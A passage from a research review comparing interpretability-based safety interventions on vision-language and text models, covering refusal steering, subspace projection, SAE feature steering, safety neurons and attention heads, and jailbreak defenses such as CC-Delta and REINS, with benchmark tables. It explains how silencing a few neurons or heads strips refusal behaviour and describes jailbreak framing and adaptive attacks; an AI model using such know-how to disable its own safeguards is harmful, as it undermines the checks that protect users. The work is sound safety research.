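| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 | 39.8, 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 | 50.1, 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 | 51.3, 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 | 50.8, 50.8 |
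| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 | 50.8, 38.2 |

The intervention is usable on Molmo2 and InternVL3.5 only with the correction; without it, both models refuse most images. For the two Qwen models, the correction is more of a trade-off. With it, Qwen3-VL refuses 13 fewer safe images per hundred, but also 19 fewer unsafe ones.

These gains are measured by whether the model refuses to describe an unsafe picture. That is a fairly strict definition of safety, because a content moderator may want such a description.

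The Qwen3.5 results also show that a test on harmless captions can miss serious damage. Under MARS, the model refused only 0.6% of the safe pictures, but its MMMU score fell by nearly 13 points. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to modest over-refusal. If so, the model refuses exam questions far more often than captions.

Refusal phrases can also mislead in the other direction, by appearing in unsafe answers. On HADES, a benchmark of harmful images used as jailbreaks, MARS raised the share of InternVL3.5's answers containing a refusal phrase from 16.7% to 88.3%. The share that a Llama Guard classifier judged safe rose less, from 62.6% to 79.8%. At least 8.5% of the answers with MARS therefore contained a refusal phrase but were judged unsafe.

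When every layer was steered instead of one, InternVL3.5's MMMU-Pro accuracy fell from 36.5% to 18.0% and Gemma 3's fell from 26.5% to 17.4%. Gemma 3 also refused only 0.8% of unsafe images, fewer than with no steering. This may well be because its output was garbled, and garbled text doesn't match a refusal phrase. Such output makes a model look less safe when researchers count refusals, but safer when they count unsafe answers. Batra and colleagues also intervened in every layer, but they removed a direction instead of amplifying one, which is probably less disruptive.

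MARS needs a model that already refuses some text requests. LLaVA-1.5 refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions, but D'Incà and colleagues still used MARS to raise its refusal of unsafe ViSU images by 28 points. PaliGemma 2 would be a harder case because it may refuse too few requests to compute a direction from.

### Projecting out an unsafe subspace

A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, removed a whole unsafe subspace from the MLP outputs in the middle layers. Their method, CARE, collects the model's states on attacks that produced harmful answers and on ordinary inputs. It subtracts each group's own average, and then looks for directions $u$ along which the attack states vary much more than the ordinary ones:

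$$\lambda(u) = \frac{u^\top C_{\text{attack}}\,u}{u^\top C_{\text{ordinary}}\,u}.$$

The matrices $C$ are the covariances of the two groups, so a direction with variance 9 on attacks and 1 on ordinary inputs has $\lambda = 9$. A refusal direction, by contrast, is a difference between averages. CARE subtracts the averages first, so it would miss a direction along which attacks differ from ordinary inputs only by a constant amount.

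With the top directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, CARE replaces the state $h$ with

$$h' = (I - UU^\top)\,h + \beta\,UU^\top h_{\text{benign}}.$$

The second term partly replaces what was removed with a typical harmless state instead of leaving zero there. The formula is a true projection only if the columns of $U$ have length 1 and are at right angles, which the paper's calculation doesn't guarantee. With a single column of length 2, for example, the formula would subtract four times the component and reverse its sign. The code may well rescale the directions first.

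CARE computes one subspace from image tokens and another from text tokens, and blends the corrections from the two. The table gives attack success rates in percent, including those for versions that omit one subspace and a version that uses random directions.

| Model | Version | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Original | 20.00 | 36.29 |
| | Random directions | 22.30 | 36.10 |
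| | Text subspace only | 10.71 | 26.73 |
| | Image subspace only | 14.30 | 17.46 |
| | Both subspaces | 6.55 | 8.72 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Original | 22.03 | 36.48 |
| | Random directions | 23.05 | 35.82 |
| | Text subspace only | 11.83 | 27.34 |
| | Image subspace only | 15.26 | 18.92 |
| | Both subspaces | 7.03 | 9.13 |

The random-direction rows are the most useful part of this table because Batra and colleagues have no such control for unsafe requests. Random directions left attack success within about two points of the original, so disturbing these layers alone didn't make the answers look safer. The control is weaker than it could be because random directions probably carry much less of the model's activity than the chosen ones.

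The image subspace helps more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture, while the text subspace helps more on JailBreakV, where most attacks are in the text.

The size of CARE's effect on LLaVA-OneVision is uncertain because the paper gives two original attack success rates on JailBreakV, 45.71% in the main comparison and 22.03% with the ablations. The final rate is 7.03% in both, so CARE lowered attack success by either 39 or 15 points.

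Some of the attack images that Fu and colleagues used to build the subspaces also came from JailBreakV. They excluded these images from the evaluation, but the test attacks may still resemble them. CARE did reduce the success of attacks that make small adversarial changes to the pixels, for example from 61% to 5% in one setting on Qwen2.5-VL.

Capability fell most on MM-Vet, by 5.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.2% for LLaVA-OneVision. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-VL lost only about 1%. This fits the earlier pattern of tests with very short answers understating the damage. The main results don't include refusals of harmless requests.

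### Steering six features towards "I can't answer that"

The experiment most similar to the single-feature one concerns unanswerable questions rather than harmful requests. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried to make LLaVA-1.6 decline questions that the picture can't answer, such as one about an object that isn't there. They built answerable and unanswerable multiple-choice questions and looked for SAE features that differed between cases where the model correctly declined and those where it correctly answered. They then added the directions of the top three "abstain" features and subtracted those of the top three "commit" features while the model read the prompt. A gate made this steering stronger when abstain features were already active.

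UNK-VQA mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, so it directly measures how many correct answers a model loses by being more cautious. The last column divides the points gained in correct abstention by the points lost in correct answers.

| Method | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Gained per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | |
| Instruction to abstain when unsure | 6.1% | 93.8% | 1.9 |
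| Fixed bonus for the "unanswerable" option | 31.2% | 43.3% | 1.6 |
| Rejecting answers the model rates as doubtful | 30.4% | 48.5% | 2.2 |
| Dense steering | 33.1% | 45.2% | 2.7 |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 2.9 |

Dr. No reduced the share of correct answers by 6 percentage points, or 16% of the model's original share. It had the best trade-off in the table, but dense steering came very close without an SAE, so the SAE adds little on this benchmark.

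The dictionary looks more useful on MM-UPD, where a model gets credit only if it answers a question correctly and also declines the unanswerable version. Dr. No scored 30.2%, 45.5% and 57.6% on the benchmark's three parts, compared with 25.9%, 40.0% and 54.8% for dense steering and 24.6%, 37.2% and 53.4% for the unsteered model. Accuracy on the ordinary questions fell by only about one point. However, on the part where the correct option is missing from the list, a simple threshold on the model's confidence scored 41.3%, much higher than Dr. No's 30.2%.

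Even for unanswerable questions, the same six features work well or poorly depending on why the question has no answer. Unsafe requests are at least as varied, so a feature that works for self-harm requests may do little for fraud. Hasanov and colleagues also tuned the number of features on validation data, and three of each kind worked best. This suggests that a few features can be enough, at least for a narrow behavior with a clearly marked option to decline.

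### Why these results can't be ranked against single-feature removal

DACO's gain of 33 or 55 points is hard to compare with the 24-point average fall for the six single features, because even without any intervention, papers report very different numbers for nominally the same model and benchmark. The table shows the share of answers that did not count as safe. For DACO, this is one minus the safety score, which only approximates a share because the judges can give partial credit.

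| Model and benchmark | DACO paper, RoBERTa-SafeEdit | DACO paper, Qwen3Guard | Another paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, JailBreakV | 44% | 46% | 20% (CARE, attack success) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MM-SafetyBench | 56% | 35% | 36% (CARE, attack success) |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MM-SafetyBench | 53% | 28% | 74% (MARS, not refused) |

The differences come from the judges, the definition of a safe answer and perhaps the choice of test items. MARS counts refusals, so a safe and helpful answer without a refusal phrase counts against the model. Because the starting values are so far apart, equal drops in points don't mean equal improvements.

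Capability scores for the same unmodified model also differ between papers. Luo and colleagues report 66.3% on MMMU for the original InternVL3.5-8B, while D'Incà and colleagues report 51.3%. That 15-point difference is much larger than most of the losses either paper attributes to steering.

The single-feature results come from VLSBench, and none of these four papers reports safety results on it. A method that amplifies refusal of harmful words could do well on JailBreakV and poorly on VLSBench, where the text alone looks harmless. The models also differ in how much refusal training they received.

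The interventions also differ in their side effects. DACO lowers scores on exam questions by a few points, MARS's main side effect is refusing safe pictures, and CARE harms open-ended answers more than multiple-choice ones. Single-feature removal seems to have smaller side effects, though its controls were too narrow to show most of these problems.

A fair comparison would apply a single feature, a group of features and a dense direction to the same model, and test all of them on the same requests with the same judge. It should also match their side effects, for example by adjusting each intervention until the model loses two points on MM-Vet or refuses 2% more harmless requests, and then compare how many unsafe answers remain. Otherwise, a worse method can easily look better because it was applied more strongly.

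## Evidence from neurons and attention heads

Neurons and attention heads are parts of the model itself, while an SAE feature comes from a dictionary trained afterwards. Several groups have silenced neurons or heads in vision-language models to see whether refusals or harmful answers depend on only a few of them. If they do, it is more plausible that removing a single direction could have as large an effect as Batra and colleagues report.

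A neuron is usually one number in an MLP's wide middle layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers. Like a feature, an active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. But training doesn't require a neuron to represent only one thing, and *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that one neuron may respond to several concepts because of superposition.

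Silencing a neuron can leave most of a concept in place while removing an unrelated one. Suppose a picture of a weapon changes the activations of two neurons by $(3, 4)$ and printed text changes them by $(5, 0)$. Silencing the first neuron leaves $(0, 4)$ of the weapon signal, or 80% of its length, and removes the whole printed-text signal. Projecting out the weapon direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead removes the whole weapon signal and leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$ of the printed-text signal, which is 80% of its length.

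An attention head is harder to compare with a feature, because a head copies information between token positions and can write along many directions. Removing a head blocks all the information it would have copied, whether or not it relates to safety.

### Finding safety neurons in ten models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters for neurons that cause refusals. They also counted each coordinate in the output of an attention block or MLP as a neuron, which gave about a million candidates per model.

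The search for neurons began by comparing activations on harmful requests that the model refused with activations on safe requests that it answered. Labeling requests by the model's behavior makes the search less likely to find neurons that only detect words such as "weapon". About 2,000 candidates per model passed this screen, and the highest-ranked went on to a causal test.

In that test, Li and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average on safe requests. They then measured how much this lowered the probability that the answer would begin like a refusal. They averaged the drop $\Delta P_n$ over 250 harmful requests and compared it with the drops for 300 control neurons:

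$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}.$$

The researchers counted a neuron as confirmed if its effect was much larger than the controls' effects, after correcting for testing many neurons. They then silenced the confirmed neurons and searched again, because other neurons can take over the same function. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in three rounds.

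The search with text requests found 48 to 130 neurons per model, or 88 on average. Silencing all of a model's text neurons lowered refusals by 9 to 33 points on held-out requests from the same sources, and by 2 to 21 points on a different dataset. Accuracy on MMLU, a text-based multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. MMMU scores also barely changed, but they started at 20% to 31%, about the level of guessing, so they had little room to fall.

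Some of these neurons seem to control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. After Li and colleagues silenced them in Gemma 4 31B, the share of answers with a stock refusal phrase fell by 23.5 points on the second dataset, but the share that GPT-4o classified as refusals fell by only 2 points. This is expected, because the causal test selected neurons by their effect on an answer's first token. In other models, the two measures fell by similar amounts.

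### Refusals of harmful text, harmful images and harmless questions

Li and colleagues also measured how often the unmodified models refuse, combining 472 harmful intents with different images and three kinds of question. The neutral question says that the image shows an activity and asks for the steps to perform it. The harmless questions are unrelated to the image. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

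| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, harmful image | Neutral question, harmful image | Harmless question, no image | Harmless question, safe image | Harmless question, harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 6.1 | 37.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 2.0 | 17.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 24.8 |
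| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 2.4 | 10.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 2.7 | 10.8 | 17.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 55.4 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

The high rates for harmful text partly result from how the researchers chose the intents, since they kept only those that at least eight of these ten models refused as plain text.

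They conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text, partly because models rarely refuse harmless questions paired with harmful images. But models should answer a harmless question that is unrelated to the image, whatever the image shows. With the neutral question, where the image determines what the user is asking for, nine of the ten models refused more than half the time. A better argument for their conclusion is that printing the harmful request in the image raised these refusal rates further, for example from 58% to 89% in InternVL3.5-8B.

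The models refused harmless questions more often when any image was present. The refusal rate averaged only about 4 percentage points higher with a harmful image than with a safe one, so most of this over-refusal isn't a response to harmful content. Some of it may occur because the picture has nothing to do with the question.

### Very few neurons for harmful images

When Li and colleagues repeated the search with harmful images and the neutral question, they found 0 to 9 neurons per model. They don't report how many of these are also among the text neurons.

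Refusals of harmful text and harmful images depend on some of the same neurons. Silencing the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful text by 43 points on average, and refusals of harmful images with the neutral question by 20 points. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, refusals fell more for images (33 points) than for text (8 points).

The image neuron results show that the effect of removing a single feature may not carry over from one set of images to another. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the search found only one image neuron. Silencing it lowered refusals by 40 points on held-out images from the same collection but had no effect on a different set of harmful images. The neuron was probably tied to something about the first collection, in which more than 80% of the harmful images came from a single dataset.

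Batra and colleagues selected and tested their features on VLSBench. Even testing on a held-out half of VLSBench wouldn't show whether a feature works only on images in that benchmark's style. To check that, they would need unsafe requests from a different source.

Li and colleagues also projected out the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs, at the layer where this worked best. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL's refusals, in points, with random directions for comparison.

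| Directions removed | Harmful text | Random, text | Harmful images | Random, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

They conclude that text safety is concentrated in about five directions while image safety needs at least 50, but the results for this model don't support that very well. After subtracting the effect of random directions, removing one image direction lowered refusals by 25 points, and removing 50 lowered them by 28. One direction therefore accounts for almost all of the effect, although no small set of neurons does.

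For text, the effect levels off early, at only 5 to 7 points. Silencing the text neurons in the same model lowered refusals by 21 points on held-out requests, so the directions probably miss most of what drives text refusals. In three other models, the effect for images grew by 9 to 35 points as the number of directions increased from 5 to 50. This fits the paper's conclusion better, but those results have no comparison with random directions.

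### SGM: dampening many neurons a little

The neurons in that study support refusal, so silencing them makes a model less safe. *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) instead weakened neurons associated with toxic output in the MLP layers of the language backbone, where image and text information have already mixed.

For each neuron $m$, they computed the probability $a_m$ that a random toxic example activates it more strongly than a random non-toxic one. A value of 0.5 means the neuron can't tell the two apart. Every neuron above 0.5 then has its activation multiplied by

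$$\lambda_m = 2(1 - a_m).$$

A neuron with $a_m = 0.6$ keeps 80% of its activation, and one with $a_m = 0.9$ keeps 20%.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced the share of harmful answers to MM-SafetyBench images from 45.0% to 4.5%. Three human annotators found a similar fall, from 48% to 5%. The main comparison was with ECSO, which left 13.5% of answers harmful. ECSO asks the model to check its own answer. If the answer seems unsafe, ECSO replaces the image with a caption and has the model answer from text alone.

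MM-Vet scores changed little with either method.

| Model | Original | ECSO | SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1 | 24.4 | 23.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 25.7 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 32.8 | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 26.1 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

The methods differ much more in how often the model refuses. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 40.7% of the time with ECSO and 0.2% with SGM, so ECSO gains much of its safety by refusing more.

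However, the sample test prompts call for a description of a picture in profane or aggressive language, so a polite description is neither harmful nor a refusal. In one example, the original model insults a tiger, and with SGM it praises the animal's strength. The tone improves, but this doesn't show that SGM would stop a model from giving harmful instructions, such as how to remove someone else's bicycle lock. ECSO's refusals also aren't necessarily over-refusals, since declining to write abuse is reasonable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their refusal rates don't measure mistakes on harmless discussions of sensitive topics.

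SGM is weak evidence that toxicity depends on a few neurons. The threshold of 0.5 is chance level, so about half of the neurons unrelated to toxicity would pass it by luck. SGM reports that the share of dampened neurons is already high at this threshold, so the result looks more like a small adjustment to a large part of the network.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of the method that used only text to identify which neurons to dampen. It matched SGM's harmful rate of 6% on 313 test items but did more damage to the model. It produced 161 answers shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 for SGM, and kept only 79% of the original MM-Vet score, compared with 93% for SGM.

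### A few early attention heads

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, looked for attention heads that refusals depend on in LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2-7B and Qwen-VL-7B. They extended a method from *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a text-only study. The method scores each head by how much removing it changes the model's final-layer states on harmful requests that the model refused. They excluded heads that also scored high on ordinary image questions.

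The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the earlier layers. Removing the top five heads raised attack success by an average of 47 points among requests the model had previously refused. The increase was 59 points for LLaVA and 67 for MiniGPT-v2, so the average implies an increase of only about 15 for Qwen-VL.

These refusals may have been easy to overturn. On MM-SafetyBench, the unmodified MiniGPT-v2 refused about 1% of requests, LLaVA 2% and Qwen-VL 9%, so the effect was largest in the models that refused least. The test included only requests that the models had initially refused, so any disturbance could only raise attack success. The researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so garbled text would also count.

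*Spot Risks Before Speaking!* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a better check on specificity. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each attention head's output to tell harmful requests from safe ones. More than half of the heads gave over 80% accuracy, so information about harm is spread across many heads. When the classifiers had only two training examples, far fewer heads reached that accuracy, and the researchers removed the best 32.

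Removing the selected heads reduced refusals by 15% and hardly changed the MM-Vet score. Removing 32 random heads did much more general damage and made the model's answers irrelevant to the question, so it is less likely that the selected heads affected refusals just by breaking the model. However, removing 64 selected heads lowered the MM-Vet score a lot. The paper is also inconsistent about whether refusals rose or fell in some of the other conditions, so the size of the effect is less certain than its specificity.

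### When a few neurons destroy all output

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, show why a large effect from a small removal can be misleading. They ranked neurons by activation strength and, for one of their two models, also by how much the loss depends on each neuron. They then silenced neurons from the top of the ranking down until the model stopped producing meaningful text.

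Removing four or five neurons from the language backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B was enough to make its answers empty or repetitive for images of all ten kinds of object tested. The number depended on which part of the MLP the neurons came from. In InstructBLIP, another model with 7 billion parameters, it took removing at least 1,000 neurons to produce this effect.

Such output would again look safe to a harm judge but unsafe to a search for refusal phrases.

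Silencing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. A larger effect than this control doesn't show that a component is specific to safety, because silencing the collapse neurons would also have a larger effect. Distinguishing safety-specific components from collapse neurons requires a comparison with ordinary tasks, including ones that need written answers.

Perplexity, which measures how predictable generated text is to a model, may not reveal early damage. In an example with car images, LLaVA's perplexity stayed stable until the fifth neuron was removed. By then, the match between its descriptions and the pictures had already fallen to a level Lu and colleagues consider close to chance.

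In LLaVA's image encoder, by contrast, Lu and colleagues had to silence 17% to 30% of the neurons before the model's descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and the text remained fluent.

Ranking neurons by activation strength identified the ones LLaVA needs to function. Batra and colleagues' filters also favor features that fire often, which may be one reason removing a minority of their candidates caused generation to collapse.

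### From neuron counts to single features

The best evidence for localization is that about 100 neurons out of a million have a large effect on text refusals in several models but little effect on MMLU scores. A single feature might not have a similar effect. If those neurons all push the residual stream along one direction, one well-chosen feature might capture most of their effect, but if they write along many directions, removing any one feature would change little.

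Researchers could check this by comparing the vectors that the safety neurons write with the decoder directions of an SAE for the same model, but none of these studies does. The image results for Qwen2.5-VL suggest that the two kinds of count can differ, since one direction had a large effect on refusals while the neuron search found almost nothing that carried over to new images.

The neuron and head removals also mostly weaken refusal, while removing Batra and colleagues' features makes answers safer. PaliGemma 2 had little refusal training, so it may have few refusal neurons. SGM also makes answers safer, but it changes a large share of the neurons at once.

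## Evidence from text-only language models

PaliGemma 2's backbone began as the text model Gemma 2. If multimodal training preserved its text features, experiments on text-only models are relevant to it. Some of those experiments also measured side effects more thoroughly than the PaliGemma 2 study did.

### How many text features survive multimodal training

Batra and colleagues matched the features of the text dictionary to those of the dictionary they retrained on PaliGemma 2. Of about 416,000 features, they classed 96.41% as preserved, 3.36% as rotated in place (the same feature with a clearly different direction) and 0.23% as new.

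The first figure probably overstates how many text features survived. The retrained dictionary began as a copy of the text dictionary, and a feature that never fires during retraining gets no training signal, so it keeps its old direction. A text feature that PaliGemma 2 had stopped using would therefore count as preserved. A preserved direction could also have a different effect, because training changed the layers that use it.

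MMDiff keeps the quarter of features whose directions changed most, but only 3.6% of all features count as rotated or new. So at least 85% of the features that pass the rotation filter are ones that the same paper calls preserved. Many of the candidate safety features may therefore be existing text features that multimodal training rotated slightly. That would make the text-only evidence more relevant to them and weaken the claim that multimodal training created them.

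Kravets and colleagues tested whether a text dictionary fits image tokens. They kept the language model frozen and trained only the projector, so their results don't show whether features persist when the language model itself changes.

With ordinary training, the text dictionary fit image tokens poorly. In Gemma 2, it reconstructed them badly in the early layers and needed many more active features than it did for text. The image tokens came to resemble text only near the end of that network, and they never did in Llama 3.1 8B.

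The poor fit mattered when Kravets and colleagues tried to remove objects from the model's answers by subtracting each object's direction. With ordinary training, Gemma 2 2B still named the object for 88 of 100 images, compared with 4 of 100 when the projector was trained to fit the dictionary.

Batra and colleagues edit only text positions, so this is less of a problem for their method than for one that edits image tokens. But it means the evidence for transfer is much better for text positions than for image positions.

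### CC-Delta: restoring what a jailbreak switches off

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened the features that are active when a model refuses. According to *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), the model refused more often, but its scores on general tests such as MMLU fell substantially as the steering got stronger.

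Assogba and colleagues think earlier attempts at SAE steering changed too few features and may have relied too much on automatic feature descriptions. Their method, CC-Delta, uses no descriptions and instead finds features whose activity changes when someone puts a harmful request inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusal training.

Take the request about opening a sibling's locked diary, first on its own and then inside a story about a locksmith who ignores all rules. The words of the request are the same in both prompts. CC-Delta averages each feature's activation over those words only, and computes the difference for each pair $i$:

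$$d_f^{(i)} = \bar{h}_f(\text{request alone}) - \bar{h}_f(\text{same words inside the jailbreak}).$$

CC-Delta discards features that differ in more than 95% of pairs, because these probably respond to the format of the jailbreak. It then uses a statistical test to keep features that shift consistently in one direction, ranks these by their median shift divided by its standard deviation, and selects the top $n$. While the model runs, CC-Delta adds each selected feature's average shift $\Delta_f$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, at one middle layer.

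Since every token gets the same shifts, the whole intervention is equivalent to adding one fixed vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{f \in \text{top } n} \Delta_f\, v_f.$$

With two features whose directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, shifts of 2 and 1, and $\alpha = 1$, the vector is $(2.6, 0.8)$ at every token. CC-Delta is therefore a form of dense steering in which the dictionary helps determine the direction. Its hundreds of features add up to a single direction, which makes the distinction between using one feature and using hundreds less clear.

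Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four instruction-tuned models. One of them, Gemma 2 2B, comes from the same base model as PaliGemma 2's backbone, and they steered it with a dictionary trained on that base model. The method worked to some extent, so the dictionary apparently remained useful after the model went through ordinary chat training.

They selected features with 2,020 pairs built from five jailbreaks, and tested on those five jailbreaks, seven others and an adaptive attack. The dense baseline was contrastive activation addition, which adds the difference between the average states on plain and jailbroken requests at the same layer. Another baseline changed only the prompt, adding a reminder to answer responsibly.

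The table shows safety scores from 0 to 100 on the twelve fixed attacks. For both steering methods, it uses the safest setting that lowered none of the three utility scores (MMLU, fluency and IFEval) by more than 10 points. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit. The last column shows the change in IFEval for CC-Delta, dense steering and the reminder, in that order.

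| Model | No defense | CC-Delta | Dense steering | Reminder | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | −9.4, −9.8, +2.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | −9.1, −7.9, −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | −6.8, −0.1, +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | −7.4, −8.8, +1.8 |

CC-Delta gained 12 points on average and dense steering gained 6. Most of the difference comes from Llama and Qwen, as the two methods were almost tied on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, dense steering had no useful setting within the 10-point limit. CC-Delta lowered IFEval scores by 7 to 9 points, but lowered MMLU scores by less than 3 points in every model.

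The reminder gained almost 9 points on average, with practically no loss on these three tests, and it beat CC-Delta on Llama. It could increase over-refusal, though, as the safety instruction in the DACO experiments did.

Without the limit on utility losses, CC-Delta reached a safety score of about 99 on every model, but this was because its answers were nearly unreadable. Its fluency score was 20 on Gemma 2 2B, 6 on Qwen and zero on the other two models.

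The adaptive attack, PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite a prompt for up to twenty turns in response to the target's answers. Under this attack, the four models had safety scores of 17 to 22 without a defense. With losses limited to 10 points, CC-Delta raised the scores to between 25 and 36, compared with 18 to 24 for dense steering. With losses of up to 25 points allowed, the ranges were 34 to 68 for CC-Delta and 18 to 48 for dense steering.

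CC-Delta is clearly the better of the two against PAIR, but the attack still succeeds most of the time unless the model loses a lot of utility. On all four models, a commercial moderation filter applied to the prompts scored higher (36 to 39) than CC-Delta did within the 10-point limit. This comparison favors the filter because Assogba and colleagues gave it the utility scores of the undefended model, which assumes that it never blocks a harmless prompt.

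The CC-Delta evaluation measured over-refusal with about 16,000 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts from OR-Bench for each setting. As safety rose, compliance with these prompts fell more slowly than IFEval scores or fluency, and CC-Delta matched or beat dense steering in most settings. The method therefore seems to harm instruction-following more than it increases over-refusal.

Assogba and colleagues conclude that effective steering often takes tens to hundreds of features. They looked up the labels for the top 25 features in Llama. The highest-ranked feature concerns freedom of speech, which seems relevant, but others have labels with no apparent connection to safety, such as web links, music artists and health-conscious beverages.

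All 25 features were less active during the jailbreak, and only six were active at all. The defense made the features more active again, whereas the PaliGemma 2 experiment made answers safer by removing a direction.

Across 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries, Assogba and colleagues also found no consistent link between reconstruction error and the trade-off between safety and utility. A dictionary can reconstruct the states better without offering better directions for steering. This is relevant to Batra and colleagues' decision to train their dictionaries only on text positions, which they justified partly by the low reconstruction error.

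### REINS: suppressing harmful content and strengthening refusal

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined removal and strengthening. Its main model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, is not instruction-tuned. In that respect, it is closer to PaliGemma 2 than the four models in the CC-Delta experiments are.

Ding and colleagues wrote a benchmark, GUISE, of 900 harmful requests with plausible cover stories. A harmless example in the same style would be a request for a screenplay scene in which someone opens a diary. Each harmful request is paired with a safe prompt on a similar topic. They revised the prompts until this model usually complied, so its starting rate of 90% harmful answers is partly by design.

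REINS lets the model begin its normal answer and uses up to 32 tokens of it to identify what the model is about to help with. It then estimates how much each SAE feature supports that content by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient of the content's log probability. It sets the 12 features with the highest estimates to zero for the rest of the run. These features differ from prompt to prompt.

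Ding and colleagues used a fixed pair of refusal features, chosen from those that were more active in refusals than in either ordinary or harmful answers. They strengthened both features during the first eight tokens of each answer. An optional gate applies the whole intervention only when the prompt's features resemble those of harmful prompts.

The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. All figures are percentages except MT-Bench scores, which rate open-ended conversation from 1 to 10. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

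| Measure | Original | REINS | REINS with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 90.3 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| Clear refusals | 3.7 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| Other safe answers | 5.7 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Collapsed output | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.0 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
| GPQA | 40.0 | 35.1 | 40.0 |
| IFEval | 41.7 | 21.4 | 41.4 |
| MT-Bench | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |
| Refusals of matched safe prompts | 3.7 | 22.3 | 4.7 |

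The PaliGemma 2 study lacks the data in the first four rows. Harmful answers fell by 64 points and clear refusals rose by 60, so collapse explains very little of the gain.

The results in the lower half of the table are hard to reconcile with Ding and colleagues' claim that REINS "largely preserves" general capability. Without the gate, the model lost about 5 points on multiple-choice tests, its MT-Bench score fell by more than half, and it refused more than one in five safe prompts. REINS also changed 26% of the multiple-choice answers, so the drop in accuracy understates its effect on those tests.

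The gate removes nearly all of these side effects. It opened for 99.3% of the harmful test prompts and only 4.3% of the matched safe ones, which makes steering hardly necessary. If the model simply refused whenever the gate opened, it would give harmful answers to less than 1% of the harmful prompts and refuse at most 8% of the safe ones. With gated REINS, it gives harmful answers to 27% of the harmful prompts and refuses about 5% of the safe ones. The gate may do worse on other data, because the same pipeline generated the prompts used to calibrate and test it.

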